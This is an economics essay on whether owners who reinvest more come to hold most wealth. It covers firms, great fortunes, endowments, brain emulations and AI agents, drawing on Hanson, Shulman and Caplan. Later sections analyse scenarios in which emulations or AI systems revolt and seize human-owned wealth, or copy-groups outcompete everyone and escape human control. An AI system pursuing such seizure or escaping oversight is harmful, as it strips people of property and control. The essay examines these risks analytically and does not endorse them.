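- People may be so bad at long-term planning that groups learned not to trust them with large plans or large piles of assets. Groups put their effort into converts, children, prestige and war instead, because the gains from those are harder to steal or mismanage.
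- Cultures may simply be slow learners. They have found ways to act for the long term in a few areas, such as religious conversion, but no general method.

Hanson leans towards slow learning as the explanation, but there is also evidence for bad planning. According to the post, projects that cost more than a billion dollars make up 8% of world output, and they usually finish late, exceed their budgets and cost more than they are worth. The post also mentions families who go from poverty to wealth and back within three generations.

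The genetic explanation looks weaker because it relies on Rogers's figure, which Robson and Szentes showed isn't a general result, and their later paper suggests that people should be more patient in groups than on their own. An explanation based on theft and bad management doesn't require a special theory of patience. If these cost a fund 3% of its wealth a year, they cancel the whole three-point advantage, and an organisation that spends its money now may have judged its successors correctly. The fate of past endowments is a more direct test.

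The explanations imply different things about AI. If genes keep returns high, the gap should last until people no longer control most investment decisions. If bad management keeps them high, honest and competent AI managers could close the gap while people still own everything.

In the sequel, *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicts that competition will eventually produce organisations that care about the distant future and can plan for it. He calls the day they become dominant "Long View Day" and wants to hasten it, because he thinks neglect of the future is arguably the world's biggest problem. No global agreement would be needed, since each nation, firm or family gains by learning to plan further ahead than its rivals.

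Hanson suspects that the main obstacle is poor accountability. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone running a fifty-year plan can have a comfortable career before it fails. He suggests using prediction markets and, if emulations exist, putting slow-running ones in charge of long-term decisions. Another option is to free some organisations from tight human control and let selection favour those that increase their assets most. Hanson admits he is wary of creating powerful entities that disagree with living people, but fears the alternative is to neglect the future permanently.

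"Eventually" could be a very long time. According to the post itself, competition has so far produced almost entirely short-term behaviour, and organisations today can reliably carry out only modest plans lasting a few years. *Long Views Are Competitive*, a later post, gives a reason to expect more selection over longer periods: a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive the next year but is less likely to survive for decades. The same is true of a firm that reinvests slightly less, provided nothing else about it or its rivals changes.

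### From genes to firms and AI systems

One of Hanson's 1997 messages contains a useful test of whether the argument applies outside biology, using memes, which are ideas or habits that spread from person to person. A gene has a 50% chance of being passed on to each child. If a meme has only a 10% chance of being passed on to whoever benefits from a sacrifice, selection among memes should favour even less patience than selection among genes.

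The same reasoning gives a discount rate for any policy that might not survive a change of generation. If a successor takes over every T years and keeps the policy with probability q, the discount rate is −(ln q)/T, plus the rate of any growth. The figures below for the firm and the AI model are invented for illustration.

| What is passed on | Chance of survival (q) | Years between successors (T) | Yearly discount rate before growth |
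|---|---|---|---|
| Gene, from mother to daughter | 50% | 28.9 | 2.4% |
| Meme, from one generation to the next | 10% | 28.9 | 8.0% |
| Firm's policy, from one chief executive to the next | 70% | 7 | 5.1% |
| AI model's policy, from one version to the next | 90% | 1 | 10.5% |
| Exact copy | 100% | Any | 0% |

By this measure, how often developers replace a model matters as much as how faithfully its spending policy is copied. If they replace it every year, the policy must have about a 98% chance of surviving each replacement to match a human gene. Hanson himself said that beings who reproduce without sex would change during their lives, so their grandchildren could be very different.

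But this discount rate applies only when spending now helps the present policy last. The mother in Rogers's model has a good alternative to saving, because consuming helps her survive and have more children. Similarly, a chief executive can protect the current policy by paying dividends so that shareholders won't replace the management, while a new factory would mostly benefit a successor who may run the firm differently.

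An owner who buys yachts has no such protection from selection, even if policies pass on unreliably. Unreliable succession is a form of leakage, but it gives the yacht buyer no advantage over a lineage that spends less and passes on its policies just as unreliably. So the main reason to expect high reinvestment among firms and AI agents is the arithmetic of growth, and the genetics adds less than Hanson's argument suggests.

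A reader of *Long Legacies* objected in the comments that discounting comes mostly from ageing and very little from kinship, because people who didn't age could invest for their own future selves instead of their children. The objection is partly right. In Rogers's model, the discount for kinship disappears when savers benefit from their own savings, and parents leave wealth to children largely because they themselves grow old.

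An AI agent that expects a better system to replace it in two years faces the same choice as an ageing parent about whether to save. The answer depends on how much its successor will resemble it. An agent that could upgrade itself and keep its goals would avoid the problem.

A firm that retains all its profits out of habit grows as fast as one that retains them because it cares about the year 3000. High reinvestors could therefore take over long before Long View Day, and they might still plan badly.

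Finally, people may decide how patient AI systems are before selection has much time to act. Developers can train a system to pay out its earnings, and customers can reject one that hoards them. This is closer to breeding than to natural selection, and breeders can preserve traits that would die out in the wild. But breeders have to notice small changes, and the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model of self-copying machines fail to notice them.

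## Testing the claim on firms, states and fortunes

Over the centuries, some firms, states and owners of fortunes have reinvested far more of their income than others. If higher reinvestment reliably led to owning nearly everything, there should be many examples by now. There are few, and whether automation changes that depends on what has prevented such concentrated ownership so far.

### Selection for profit

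Two American economists gave the best-known version of the argument for firms. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that the economic system selects firms that make profits, whatever reasoning led to those profits. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a business whose decisions happen to maximise its returns will gain resources to expand, while others lose them. He concluded that economists may assume firms maximise expected profit, even if no manager ever calculates it. Alchian was more cautious, arguing that a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals.

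Sidney Winter, who later helped to develop evolutionary theories of the firm, objected in the 1960s that profit alone doesn't make a firm grow. The firm has to reinvest the profit, and the habits that produced it have to last. A firm that earns 20% and pays it all out stays the same size, while a rival that earns 8% and reinvests everything doubles every nine years. A firm that profited from a lucky guess may guess differently next time.

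Market power causes another problem. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a large firm can outlast its profit-maximising rivals through spite, which means giving up some profit in a way that hurts them more than itself.

### Firms that pay their owners too well

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach almost the opposite conclusion to Friedman's. In their model, discussed earlier, the firms that serve their owners best don't last. Each firm has a stock of capital that rises or falls with random earnings, and the firm fails if the stock reaches zero. Its managers decide how much to pay out, and "profit" means the expected discounted value of those payments.

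A bigger reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the last, and investors have to wait longer for their money. Above some level, an extra dollar is worth more paid out than kept. A profit-maximising firm therefore pays no dividends until its reserve reaches that level, then pays out any excess. Because its capital never rises above that level, a long enough run of losses eventually ruins it.

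A firm that pays out less than it earns on average may escape. If it starts with capital y, earns m a year on average with variance σ², and pays out a fixed w a year, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/σ²).

Take a firm that starts with $10 million and earns an average of $2 million a year, with a standard deviation of $5 million. If investors discount at 5% a year, the model gives these results:

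| Payments to investors | Chance of surviving forever | Value to investors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $0 |
| $1 million a year | 55% | $13.7 million |
| $1.5 million a year | 33% | $17.3 million |
| Everything above a reserve of $20.7 million | 0% (average life 64 years) | $27.9 million |

Investors would prefer the last policy. But the firm that pays $1 million a year is still worth more than the $10 million it raised, so it can find investors unless competition for investors' money is very strong. Firms like this can therefore make up nearly all the survivors.

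This is a serious problem for Friedman's argument, but it doesn't mean that cautious firms take over. In the example, the firm that pays $1 million a year adds an average of only $1 million to its capital each year, however big it gets. Shareholders of the firm that fails can also invest the money it paid them somewhere else, so a family could in principle outlive and outgrow every firm it has owned.

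### What predicts a firm's growth

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection*, followed Italian and French industrial firms with at least 20 employees from about 1990 to 2004. The more productive firms stayed more profitable for years. But productivity and profitability were each at most weakly linked to sales growth.

Manufacturing data for France, Germany, Britain and the United States show a weak link between productivity and firm growth. In a typical industry, productivity accounts for 14% to 19% of the variation in firms' sales growth, and nearly all of that comes from recent changes in productivity. A firm that becomes 10% more productive grows about two percentage points faster that year, but keeping its lead adds almost nothing to its growth afterwards. So a permanent advantage produces one small gain in size, whereas the forecast depends on a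 lasting difference in growth rates.

Workers also move only slowly towards better firms. In the median industry, this movement contributed about 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States and 6% in Britain, while its contribution in Germany was slightly negative. The rest came from improvements within firms.

Profit isn't a much better guide to growth. Alex Coad's *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"* tracked 9,721 French manufacturing firms from 1996 to 2002. Past profits raised later growth in sales and employment, but lowered growth in value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs). Coad and Rao's *Firm growth and R and D expenditure* found that growth in profits had little detectable link to later spending on research. Firms raised that spending after their sales and workforce had grown. Coad, Rao and Tamagni's *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing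 firms* found that employment growth came before sales growth, and that profits mostly adjusted to the other changes.

In the United States, the link between a business's productivity and its growth has weakened. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, measured how strongly businesses' employment responds to their productivity. For young high-tech firms, the response since 2000 has been half to two thirds of its 1990s peak.

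These studies test the forecast only partially, because they mostly measure things related to the return (r), while an owner's growth also depends on the reinvestment rate (s), by the formula g = s × r. If firms differ greatly in how much they want to expand, for reasons that have little to do with profitability, then profits will predict growth poorly even though reinvested profits compound as usual. Firms can also borrow or sell shares to expand before they have earned the profits to pay for it.

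The evidence therefore counts against the idea that the best-run firms steadily take over the economy through competition. It doesn't show what would happen if some firms kept both a strong urge to expand and a good return for a century. Few firms survive that long. Bottazzi and colleagues report that about half of new firms disappear within five years in every country with data.

### Countries that invested more

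Countries that invest a larger share of their output for decades do not always gain a larger share of world output. China has invested between a third and nearly half of its output since 1980, and its share of world output at market exchange rates has risen from about 2% to about 17%. The United States has invested only about a fifth, but it produces roughly a quarter of world output today, as it did in 1980. Japan has invested a larger share than the United States throughout, but its share of world output has fallen from a peak of nearly 18% in the mid-1990s to about 4%, partly because the yen lost value.

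Falling returns were a bigger problem in the Soviet Union. After the Second World War, the government kept raising the share of output it invested, but growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1950s to about 2% in the 1980s. The country was running short of workers to operate the new machines, and it was bad at inventing better machines.

Robert Solow's growth model, a standard tool since the 1950s, explains why investing more has limited effects. In its usual form, output per worker in the long run is proportional to

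i^(a/(1 − a)),

where i is the share of output invested and a is capital's share of income. If a is one third, the exponent is one half. A country that invests 40% of its output then ends up about 1.4 times as productive per worker as an otherwise identical country that invests 20%. After that, both grow at the same speed. Most of China's gain must therefore have come from other sources, such as foreign technology and the move of workers from farms to factories.

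The effect of investing more grows sharply as machines take over more of the work. If capital's share of income is two thirds, investing twice as much makes a country four times as productive in the long run. If the share is 90%, it makes the country 512 times as productive, although getting there takes much longer, and at 100% there is no limit. So the modest gains of high-investing countries in the past are poor evidence about a fully automated economy.

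Automation could also stop poor countries from catching up with rich ones. Trammell and Patel point out that the poorest countries have grown faster than the richest, on average, for about 75 years. They did so by importing equipment and methods that made better use of their workers. If production no longer depends on workers, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person.

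### What the rich save and earn

Private fortunes are closest to the case of Ada and Ben, and two of the conditions for a takeover seem to hold. The rich save more. *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich* cites American research that links higher lifetime income to higher saving, and Norwegian records in which saving rates rise with wealth. In Norway, this is mostly because richer households own more assets that go up in price and rarely sell them to spend the gain, so they don't need to be especially frugal.

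The rich also tend to earn more on what they own. Piketty compared the returns of American university endowments from 1980 to 2010. Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10% a year after inflation, while the smallest endowments earned about 6%, even before any difference in spending. Piketty attributes the gap to big funds being able to hire better managers and choose from more investments. The advantage of having more investments to choose from may be growing, since Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

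If their wealth grows four percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, owners who start with 1% of all wealth should have half of it after 115 years. The great fortunes of a century ago haven't grown like this. When John D. Rockefeller died in 1937, he was worth about 1.5% of a year's American output, and his descendants' wealth is now a far smaller share.

If the heirs' wealth had simply grown as fast as the economy, it would still equal 1.5% of American output, which is now a little under half a trillion dollars and not enough to make them trillionaires, as Patel suggests. To have trillions, they would have had to earn the return on the whole stock market and reinvest nearly all of it. The example still shows how much wealth can disappear from a family in three or four generations.

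### How fortunes are lost

Heirs are the most familiar reason fortunes don't last. Patel argues that they often manage money worse than the people who made it, so it grows more slowly than the economy. According to research that Trammell and Patel cite, about half of the money people leave is left by accident, because they died sooner than they had planned for. Some founders don't trust their children with their money, or don't much care whether their children inherit it, and give it to foundations that spend it.

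Suppose heirs lose every fortune once a generation, or about every thirty years. High reinvestors then lose an average of one thirtieth of their wealth a year to spenders. With a growth gap of four percentage points, the balance δ/Δ worked out earlier leaves spenders with about 83% of all wealth indefinitely. High reinvestors who start with 1% would need about 410 years to reach 8%. If heirs lost only one fortune in four each generation, spenders would keep about 21%.

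Founders have tried to keep heirs away from the money, but then they depend on trustees. Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber baron who died in 1919, locked up most of his estate until 21 years after the death of his last surviving grandchild. By one estimate, its value in today's money fell from about $400 million to $100 million, or about 1.5% a year, during a century of rapid American growth, even though there was no great scandal and heirs received few payments.

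Benjamin Franklin's trustees did better with the £1,000 he left to each of Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be lent at interest for 200 years. Boston's fund reached about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2.3 million, for returns of about 2% a year after inflation. But Boston's fund would have needed roughly $150 million to keep pace with the American economy. Franklin had told the cities to spend about three quarters of the money after the first century, which explains a factor of four in this roughly thirtyfold shortfall. Low returns explain the remaining factor of seven or eight.

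A fund's growth can also provoke political opposition. The London merchant Peter Thellusson, who died in 1797, left more than £600,000 to accumulate untouched through the lives of his sons and grandsons. Parliament feared the sums that compound interest might produce, and in 1800 it restricted such wills. It let Thellusson's own will stand, but lawsuits and bad management consumed so much that the heirs eventually received little more than the original sum.

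States have often seized the largest endowments. English monasteries owned perhaps a quarter of the country's land when Henry VIII closed them in the 1530s. In Japan, the warlord Oda Nobunaga destroyed Buddhist monasteries that had become military powers. If losses rise with size, they can stop a takeover even if small fortunes are quite safe. Suppose the yearly loss is proportional to the high reinvestors' share of wealth and would reach 4% if they owned everything. With a four-point growth gap, their share would stop rising at half.

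The waqf, an endowment under Islamic law, is probably the largest experiment in permanent ownership. A founder could dedicate property forever to a mosque, hospital or other purpose, and Muslims created many thousands of these endowments. Few have survived with their wealth intact. Some founders wrote rules so strict that the endowment couldn't adapt when its purpose became useless. Looser rules made it easier for managers to divert the money, and governments eventually took over many of those that remained.

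The waqfs are weaker evidence about reinvestment than their number suggests, because most spent their income on the services they provided. Their failures also weren't independent. If a conquest or reform wipes out every endowment in a region once in two centuries on average, each has less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years, even if nothing else can destroy it. Thousands of failures may therefore reflect a handful of shared disasters. Some endowments have done much better. Several Oxford and Cambridge colleges still own land they received in the Middle Ages.

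An owner can also fall behind without spending or losing anything, by missing the few investments that produce most of the gains. Suppose 100 companies start out equally valuable. Over a century, 96 of them keep their value and four grow 600-fold, so the whole market grows 25-fold. An owner who picks ten companies at random has a 65% chance of missing all four winners. Missing them reduces growth as much as spending an extra 3.2% of wealth every year.

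Patel thinks old fortunes faded partly because their owners missed the winning companies, since investors had no index funds for most of the twentieth century. But spenders may still lose share to thrifty owners when many of those owners miss the winners. If thrifty owners as a group hold the same mix of companies as everyone else, together they earn the market return, and the gains go to the luckiest of them. Spenders gain only if they own the winners themselves, as when a founder who started with little gets rich and then spends the money.

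### Patience and the long fall in interest rates

Families can lose their money and still pass on the habit of saving. The nearest thing to long-run evidence of this is Stefanski and Trew's theory that selection for patience has lowered interest rates. Real interest rates have fallen from around 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today, and the return on English land fell from about 10% in the thirteenth century to between 1% and 2%. *Patience Breeds Interest* (Stefanski and Trew, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, gives rates of 20% to 25% for ancient Sumer and 9% to 12% for Egypt in the first century.

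Incomes barely grew before 1800 and grew faster afterwards. By the saving formula used earlier, this should have raised interest rates, but rates fell, so the authors infer that people became more patient. They also analyse a German survey of about 30,000 people, in which those who rated themselves as more patient had more children, even after allowing for age and income.

Their model assumes that children inherit their parents' discount rate exactly. Each family line's share of total consumption then follows the share equation, with the difference between discount rates as Δ. The average discount rate falls each year by the variance of discount rates across lines, by the same reasoning as in Fisher's theorem. A fall of 11 percentage points over 650 years therefore requires a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. That seems modest, though it would have to be larger if children only partly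 inherited their parents' patience.

Stefanski and Trew accept that safer lending could explain the fall in interest rates in ancient times. They think it explains less of the fall since the Middle Ages, because their figures come from the leading borrowers of each period, such as Genoa in the fourteenth century and the United States in the twentieth. But even the safest medieval borrower was probably riskier than the American government.

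If they are right, selection for thrift has been working for centuries despite all the lost fortunes. It would also have partly weakened itself, because as the patient lines take over, the remaining people differ less in patience and the growth gap between them shrinks. New kinds of owner, with discount rates outside the human range, could widen that gap again.

### If owners never died

Trammell and Patel expect many of these losses to disappear if owners live indefinitely or can control their wealth after death. They note that family trusts can already stop heirs from spending quickly, and that AI systems may be much easier to commit to a policy than people are. Some causes of loss would be much easier to remove than others:

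| Cause of loss | If owners never die | If owners can bind their successors |
|---|---|---|
| Heirs who spend or manage badly | Mostly ends | Mostly ends |
| Gifts to charities that spend | Falls, because many donors give near the end of life | Ends if the charity must reinvest |
| Bad trustees | Ends if owners manage their own money | Continues unless the managers are also competent |
| Confiscation | Continues | Continues |
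| Missed winners | Continues for owners with few investments | Ends under a rule to buy the whole market, if private companies are open to the fund |

Even an owner who lived forever might eventually tire of accumulating wealth, as Imas would expect. Binding rules solve that problem but bring back the rigidity of the waqf. They may work better for a fund that exists only to grow, since an instruction to hold a share of everything and reinvest the income is much easier to follow for centuries than instructions for running a hospital.

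Automation could also reduce the turnover that new founders create among the wealthiest. Today, founders of successful companies keep part of the gains, so the largest new fortunes don't all go to people who were already the largest investors. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when the entrepreneurs are themselves capital that someone owns.

Confiscation is the hardest loss to prevent. Few people have reason to defend a fund that keeps growing and pays nobody, and the larger it gets, the more others gain by seizing it. If death accounts for two thirds of the yearly loss of one thirtieth, removing that part cuts the loss to about 1.1% a year and spenders' lasting share from 83% to 28%. To push that share below 5%, high reinvestors would have to keep all other losses combined under 0.2% a year, equivalent to losing everything less than once in 500 years on average.

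## Working through the brain-emulation economy

An emulation, or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain. It could live indefinitely by keeping backups, so it would not have to leave its wealth to heirs and trustees, who lost many old fortunes. It could also copy itself, and the copies would be ready to work at once. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) works out what kind of economy this would produce, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) develops the scenario at book length. Both assume that engineers learn to scan and run a human brain before anyone can build an equally capable program from scratch.

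### Copying until wages fall

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who exists only as software. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have to find its own job. She agrees if the copy would earn enough for a life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy can borrow the money for its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

She keeps agreeing to new copies until contract lawyers' pay falls to her minimum. A few ems who reason this way are enough to push pay down to about the lowest amount that any capable em will accept, as long as they can't conspire to keep wages up. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person. The same thing happens after a delay in trades that no em has learned yet, because lenders will pay for training if future wages cover it. In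 Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people.

Wages can't stay below the cost of running a mind. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* treats this cost as a kind of rent. Whoever buys a computer has to earn interest on its price and make up for its loss of value as computers get cheaper. A machine mind's yearly wage is then

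w = (I + d)P,

where P is the price of the hardware for one mind, I is the interest rate and d is the yearly rate at which hardware prices fall. Suppose the hardware costs $10,000, interest is 5% and prices halve every two years, so that d is about 35%. The wage is about $4,000 a year, and two years later it is about $2,000. A person doing the same work would earn no more than that.

With only people working, output in the model grows by 4.3% a year. Once machines can do every job, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months, because the workforce can grow as fast as factories build computers. By the model's equations, the number of machine minds grows by about 80% a year, so output per mind falls. If people keep a fixed share of capital, their income grows as fast as the economy. If customers insist on human workers for a few services, output doubles every 27 months, and human wages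 rise with it.

Faster growth should also raise interest rates. Under the saving formula used earlier, owners with a 3% discount rate and logarithmic utility would require a return of about 48% in an economy growing at 45%. The wage in the example would then start at about $8,300 but still halve every two years.

In the book, Hanson assumes that output doubles every month. He cites 3D printers that can make half of their own parts in about three days, and the size of the jumps in growth when farming and then industry began. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2016, objected that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to shortages of raw materials, would prevent this. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, but Caplan still put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at most, even if ems exist.

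Hanson seems far too confident in that figure, since his evidence is thin and the other half of the printer's parts may be much harder to make. The argument about wages depends only on cheap copying and willing workers, not on monthly doubling.

### Which ems multiply, and which get rich

The growth model does not include selection. People in the model get richer because Hanson assumes they keep a fixed share of capital, an assumption that contradicts the forecast. Selection enters the analysis when we ask who pays for new copies.

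Hanson expects lenders to look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, since they are most likely to repay. Over many rounds of copying, selection should favour lineages that earn the highest long-term return on everything they pay for, including copies, training and leisure. Lineages that are reluctant to copy themselves fall behind. Those that copy themselves just because they like company become numerous for a while but later lose out in both wealth and numbers. Rest persists if it makes an em work better, whereas spending on "frills" that don't raise productivity tends to disappear.

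Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose a copy has a small chance of earning a fortune and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse to create it, but others would regard its end as no worse than forgetting a party. Hanson expects the second attitude to prevail. The copies' risks of failure are independent, so a large lineage can absorb the losses.

A footnote to the 1994 article reaches something close to the Kelly rule for the lineage's total wealth. It supposes that evolution favours lineages that care only about expected wealth, up to the point where they own the world. That limit rules out the huge but rare fortunes that make betting everything look good on average.

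But a clan, meaning all the copies of one person, can become numerous without becoming rich. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of hardware and interest, a copy that runs on borrowed money has nothing left to save. Ten billion copies of one lawyer could have no wealth between them, while the returns went to the owners of the computers and the loans. A clan can build a fortune only if it starts with capital or has a skill that rivals can't match. Near-subsistence wages are the bleakest part of Hanson's forecast for ems, but they also slow the transfer of wealth from human owners to ems.

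Selection for better workers would also run much faster than selection for thrift. Lenders can back a better worker with large sums at once, so a few clans could fill most jobs quickly. Thrifty clans gain share only as their returns compound, and Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two by the calendar. Even if capital doubles every month, a clan that starts with 1% of all wealth needs to reinvest 28 percentage points more of its income than everyone else to own half within two years. If it reinvests only five points more, it needs 11 years.

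Fast-running ems also have less reason to save. Suppose an em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so that it experiences a year in less than nine hours. Capital that doubles every month then earns only about 0.8% per subjective year. If the em discounts the future by 2.4% per subjective year, it will want to spend its savings. A person who discounts at the same rate per calendar year would reinvest nearly everything.

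Hanson wrote in 1994 that investing would look less attractive to fast brain emulations (ems) with unchanged values, and that if fast ems drove up market interest rates, slower individuals would be much more tempted to save. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would need a discount rate of 0.003% per experienced year to be as patient as a person with a rate of 3%. Human owners would therefore start out more patient than fast ems, though selection might eventually produce ems with such low rates, or a clan could let its slow-running members manage its money.

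### Human owners at the start

Humans own everything when the em economy begins. In the book, Hanson expects them to lose their jobs and live far from the em cities, mostly in comfort, on investment income. Those who have only their labour to sell could end up with nothing. In 1994 he advised readers to hold many kinds of assets and, if possible, to sell part of their future wages in exchange for shares. He wrote that those who avoided becoming heavily copied ems should expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage" with a declining share of total wealth.

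We can use the share equation to estimate how fast that decline would be. Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, em clans own 1% and reinvest all their income, and capital doubles every month. After two years, people still own about 95% if they consume a tenth of their income, and about 99% if they consume 5% of their wealth each year. Their share falls to about 2% if they consume half of their income, which is hard to imagine at such high returns. People are therefore unlikely to lose most of their share through ordinary consumption during so short an era, but they could lose it through seizure, however little they consume.

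Hanson offers "a reasonable hope" that ems would leave human property alone. Today's workers don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial system everyone uses, and partly because they know and like many retirees. The 1994 article compares a revolt by ems to short people deciding to kill all the tall ones. Such revolts are rare among people who live and work together and more common between groups that live apart, so the article recommends integrating ems into society.

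Caplan objected that a small risk per em generation becomes a large risk per human lifetime, because ems could experience thousands of years during one calendar year. If each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, a hundred generations in a year produce a risk of about 40% for that year. In his summary on Bet On It, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan adds that the risk would probably grow, because after a few generations ems would have their own identity and social circles, while humans would own most of the wealth and contribute no work.

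Hanson replied that he had offered a hope and no guarantees, and could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan pointed to a real gap when he asked what was wrong with the calculation. The 0.5% is invented, and a long-standing arrangement might get safer with time. But Hanson's hope relies on social ties to living people, and those ties would weaken over a hundred em generations. Diversifying wouldn't protect human owners either, because a single revolt could take everything from all of them at once.

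Caplan doesn't expect the revolt. He thinks employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, so humans would stay in charge. A reader of that post also expected humans to stay in control, and Hanson replied in a comment that shareholders have little control over public companies.

Caplan also asked why employers wouldn't use pain to make ems work harder. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to motivate only routine physical labour, and that the few hundred most productive people alive don't work under such threats. Caplan countered that those people can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not, produced a bomb quickly.

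The dispute matters for the forecast because it determines whose saving counts. If ems are docile and own nothing, selection for reinvestment acts on their human owners, and the em economy resembles an economy of AI-run firms. If ems are free, thrifty clans can accumulate capital of their own. Hanson claimed only that there was no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves, not that none would be.

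### Groups of copies that act as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that the winners would be groups of related ems whose members willingly accept deletion for the group's sake. Such a group could save an em at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply productivity several times on tasks shorter than an hour. The group could also test different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best result and delete the others.

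In an economy where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a modest advantage in productivity is enough to price out competitors. Suppose a computer rents for $100 a day and an ordinary em produces $100 of work on it. If the group's ems produce $130, the group can offer $110 for the computer, and ordinary ems that live on their wages can no longer afford to run.

Shulman's group also gains by limiting its own numbers. If every improved em copied itself freely, competition among the copies would drive down the price of their work until little profit was left. A group with shared aims can stop copying before that point and spend the profit on further research. So the lineage that reinvests most successfully may make fewer copies than it could.

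Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain. Evolution has produced strong loyalty within bodies and small teams but much less in larger groups. Ordinary contracts could achieve most of the same gains, since an em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Replacing every worker with a fresh copy of one template would also lose what the specialised copies had learned. Hanson concluded that em organisations might be somewhat larger than today's, but he saw no reason to expect one to cover the world.

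Hanson seems right about ordinary business, where courts can enforce contracts. Shulman's argument is stronger where they can't, as with stolen copies or war. Most people would see a surprise attack that destroyed their enemy but killed 90% of their own population as a disaster, while a group that deletes and replaces its members every day might see those losses as a temporary shortage of hardware. It is doubtful that copies would accept deletion, and Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, calls this a huge potential source of conflict.

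In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what such competition would do to activities that don't pay. In one of his scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it better, until no conscious person remains. In another, minds stay conscious but give up play, humour and hobbies. Some of these activities may have evolved as hard-to-fake displays of ability, which minds wouldn't need if others could inspect them directly. Bostrom's remedy is a single authority able to restrain competition. Shulman thinks superorganisms might make such an authority easier to create, since identical, trusted copies could police an agreement.

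Competition removes unprofitable pleasures much faster from ems who live on wages than from ems who own capital. An em whose wages only equal its costs can't afford a hobby. If an owner spends 1% of its wealth on music each year, that wealth grows only one percentage point a year more slowly. If a group of such owners starts with 99% of all wealth and everyone else spends nothing on pleasures like this, the group still owns half after 460 years. Unprofitable pleasures could therefore last for centuries among owners, even if workers lost them within months.

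### Colonists with nothing to spare

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes a setting where even owners must go without luxuries. Roughly a million years from now, colonists are spreading from star to star. A "seed", which might be as small as a grain of pollen, lands at an unoccupied site, builds an economy there and launches seeds of its own. Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has the same methods. The colonization frontier is too far from any government for anyone to control it.

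Colonists who are slightly slower than their competitors get hardly any of the new territory, whereas an actor that grows more slowly in an economy keeps a shrinking share. A colonization wave that moves at a tenth of the speed of light covers 10,000 light-years in 100,000 years. Colonists who move 1% more slowly are by then 100 light-years behind, and others have taken the best sites ahead of them.

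Colonists at the front therefore spend little on luxuries and grow as fast as they can, even if that ruins the site. They launch new seeds only when local growth begins to slow. They accept journeys so dangerous that, on average, only one seed from each colony succeeds, but they are more wary of dangers that could destroy a whole region's seeds at once. Those who fall behind gamble on extreme speeds, because a safe speed would never return them to the front.

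Life behind the front could be quite different. Conquering a developed colony takes more resources than it gains, so early settlers can keep what they have. The race selects only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind, and Hanson says their later behavior may be "somewhat arbitrary". They end up with most of the resources, since 97% of an expanding sphere's volume lies behind the front if the front is the outer 1% of the radius. Descendants of the fastest reinvestors would own nearly everything, but most of them might no longer reinvest like their ancestors.

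The model also requires colonists to vary in character and to pass it on reliably for many generations. A strong government could prevent the race if it acted before the first colonists got too far away. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that the scenario would fit at least 5% of our descendants.

### From scanned minds to trained ones

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which left plenty of time for ems to arrive first. AI systems trained on data have since advanced much further than brain emulation, so ems now look unlikely to arrive first. Much of the economics of the em scenario still applies to trained systems. Hanson's growth model covers any machine that can replace workers, and Shulman's 2010 talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* extended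 the argument about superorganisms to intelligent software in general.

| Step in the argument | With ems | With trained AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | True once someone has scanned a brain | Already true |
| A few minds do most of the work | Lenders choose a few hundred people | Customers choose a few leading models |
| The price of work falls to running costs | Some ems must accept a bare living | Developers must compete; the AI's consent isn't needed |
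| Workers can accumulate wealth | Possible if ems are free and have capital | Possible only if AI agents control assets |
| Selection removes frills | It works against human desires | Training may leave few frills to remove |
| Owners keep their property | Depends on shared law and social ties | Shared law might help; social ties may not exist |

The biggest difference is where the workers' values come from. Ems inherit human desires, so employers have to search for people who happen to want long hours and many copies of themselves. Hanson told Horgan that programmers can explicitly write desires into a program. Trained systems fall between these cases because developers influence their tendencies through training and testing but can't write them in directly. Developers can produce a tireless worker more easily than an em employer could find one, but they may also produce tendencies they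 didn't intend.

Deletion also becomes a smaller obstacle. Developers already run many temporary copies of a language model from the same saved state, much as Shulman imagined for ems. A company can therefore get most of a superorganism's productivity, and keep the profit, without persuading any worker to accept deletion.

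## Observing AI agents and AI companies that handle money today

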